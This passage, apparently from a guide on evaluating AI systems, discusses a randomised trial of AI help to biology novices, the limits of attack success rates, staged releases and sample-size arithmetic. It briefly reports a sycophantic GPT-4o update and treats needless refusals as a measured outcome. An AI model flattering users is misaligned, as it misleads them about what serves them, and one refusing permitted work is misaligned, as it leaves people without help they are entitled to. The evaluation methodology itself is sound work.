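AI models do better than experts on some tests of biological knowledge and of planning laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus.

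Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Someone who had seen only the benchmark scores might have expected the AI group to do much better. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required specific DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The trial had too few successes to show that AI gave no help. Its results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI got further through the tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may help more, but no comparable laboratory trial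 of 2026 models seems to exist.

The trial lasted eight weeks and studied people who followed the rules. Real attackers can take longer, work together and switch to another model. A company can put the success rate of known attacks on its scorecard, but it shouldn't treat that rate as a forecast of how much harm attackers will do.

### Learning from a staged release

In a staged release, the company gives a system to a small group first and expands access only if the results are good. This lets the company observe outcomes that no test can reproduce, including how customers adapt to the system. It also lets the company see some outcomes for borderline systems it would otherwise have refused, which reduces the problem of selective labels.

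The company should choose at random which customers get the new version and compare them with the rest. If it asks for volunteers, it may get enthusiasts who would have liked any version. It should also decide beforehand which outcomes to measure, how long each stage will last and when to stop. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group before the launch, but the users' approval was a poor measure of whether the model was good for them.

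How large a stage needs to be depends on how common the outcome is. The company needs about 8,000 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in needless refusals from 5% to 6%, if the requests are independent. It needs about 235,000 users in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in serious complaints from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users.

The rule of three also shows how quickly the company can expand. After n uses without a failure, the upper limit is 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the expected number of failures could be as high as:

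**kn × 3/n = 3k**

Doubling the number of uses therefore risks up to about six failures, and increasing it tenfold risks up to about 30, however large the first stage was. Six wrongly issued refunds may be acceptable, but if one failure could kill many people, even the first stage may be too dangerous.

Releasing a system in stages works best when harm appears quickly and the company can withdraw it, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model. A staged release provides little evidence about harm that builds up over years, and attackers may wait until everyone has access.

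| Outcome | Best approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary use | Scorecard | Many similar cases, and tests on real traffic usually come within a factor of two to five |
| Refusals | Scorecard | Easy to measure, although needless refusals still need their own test |
| Productivity gains | Staged release | Faster work on one task may add little finished work |
| Adoption | Staged release | It depends on customers and competitors as well as on the product |
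| Common misuse, such as refund fraud | Staged release with monitoring | Attackers adapt, but the company can respond before losses grow |
| Severe misuse | Not predictable from present evidence | Nobody knows who will try or how, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to real success |
| Other rare severe harm | Not predictable from present evidence | Clean tests allow too many failures, and waiting for outcomes is too dangerous |
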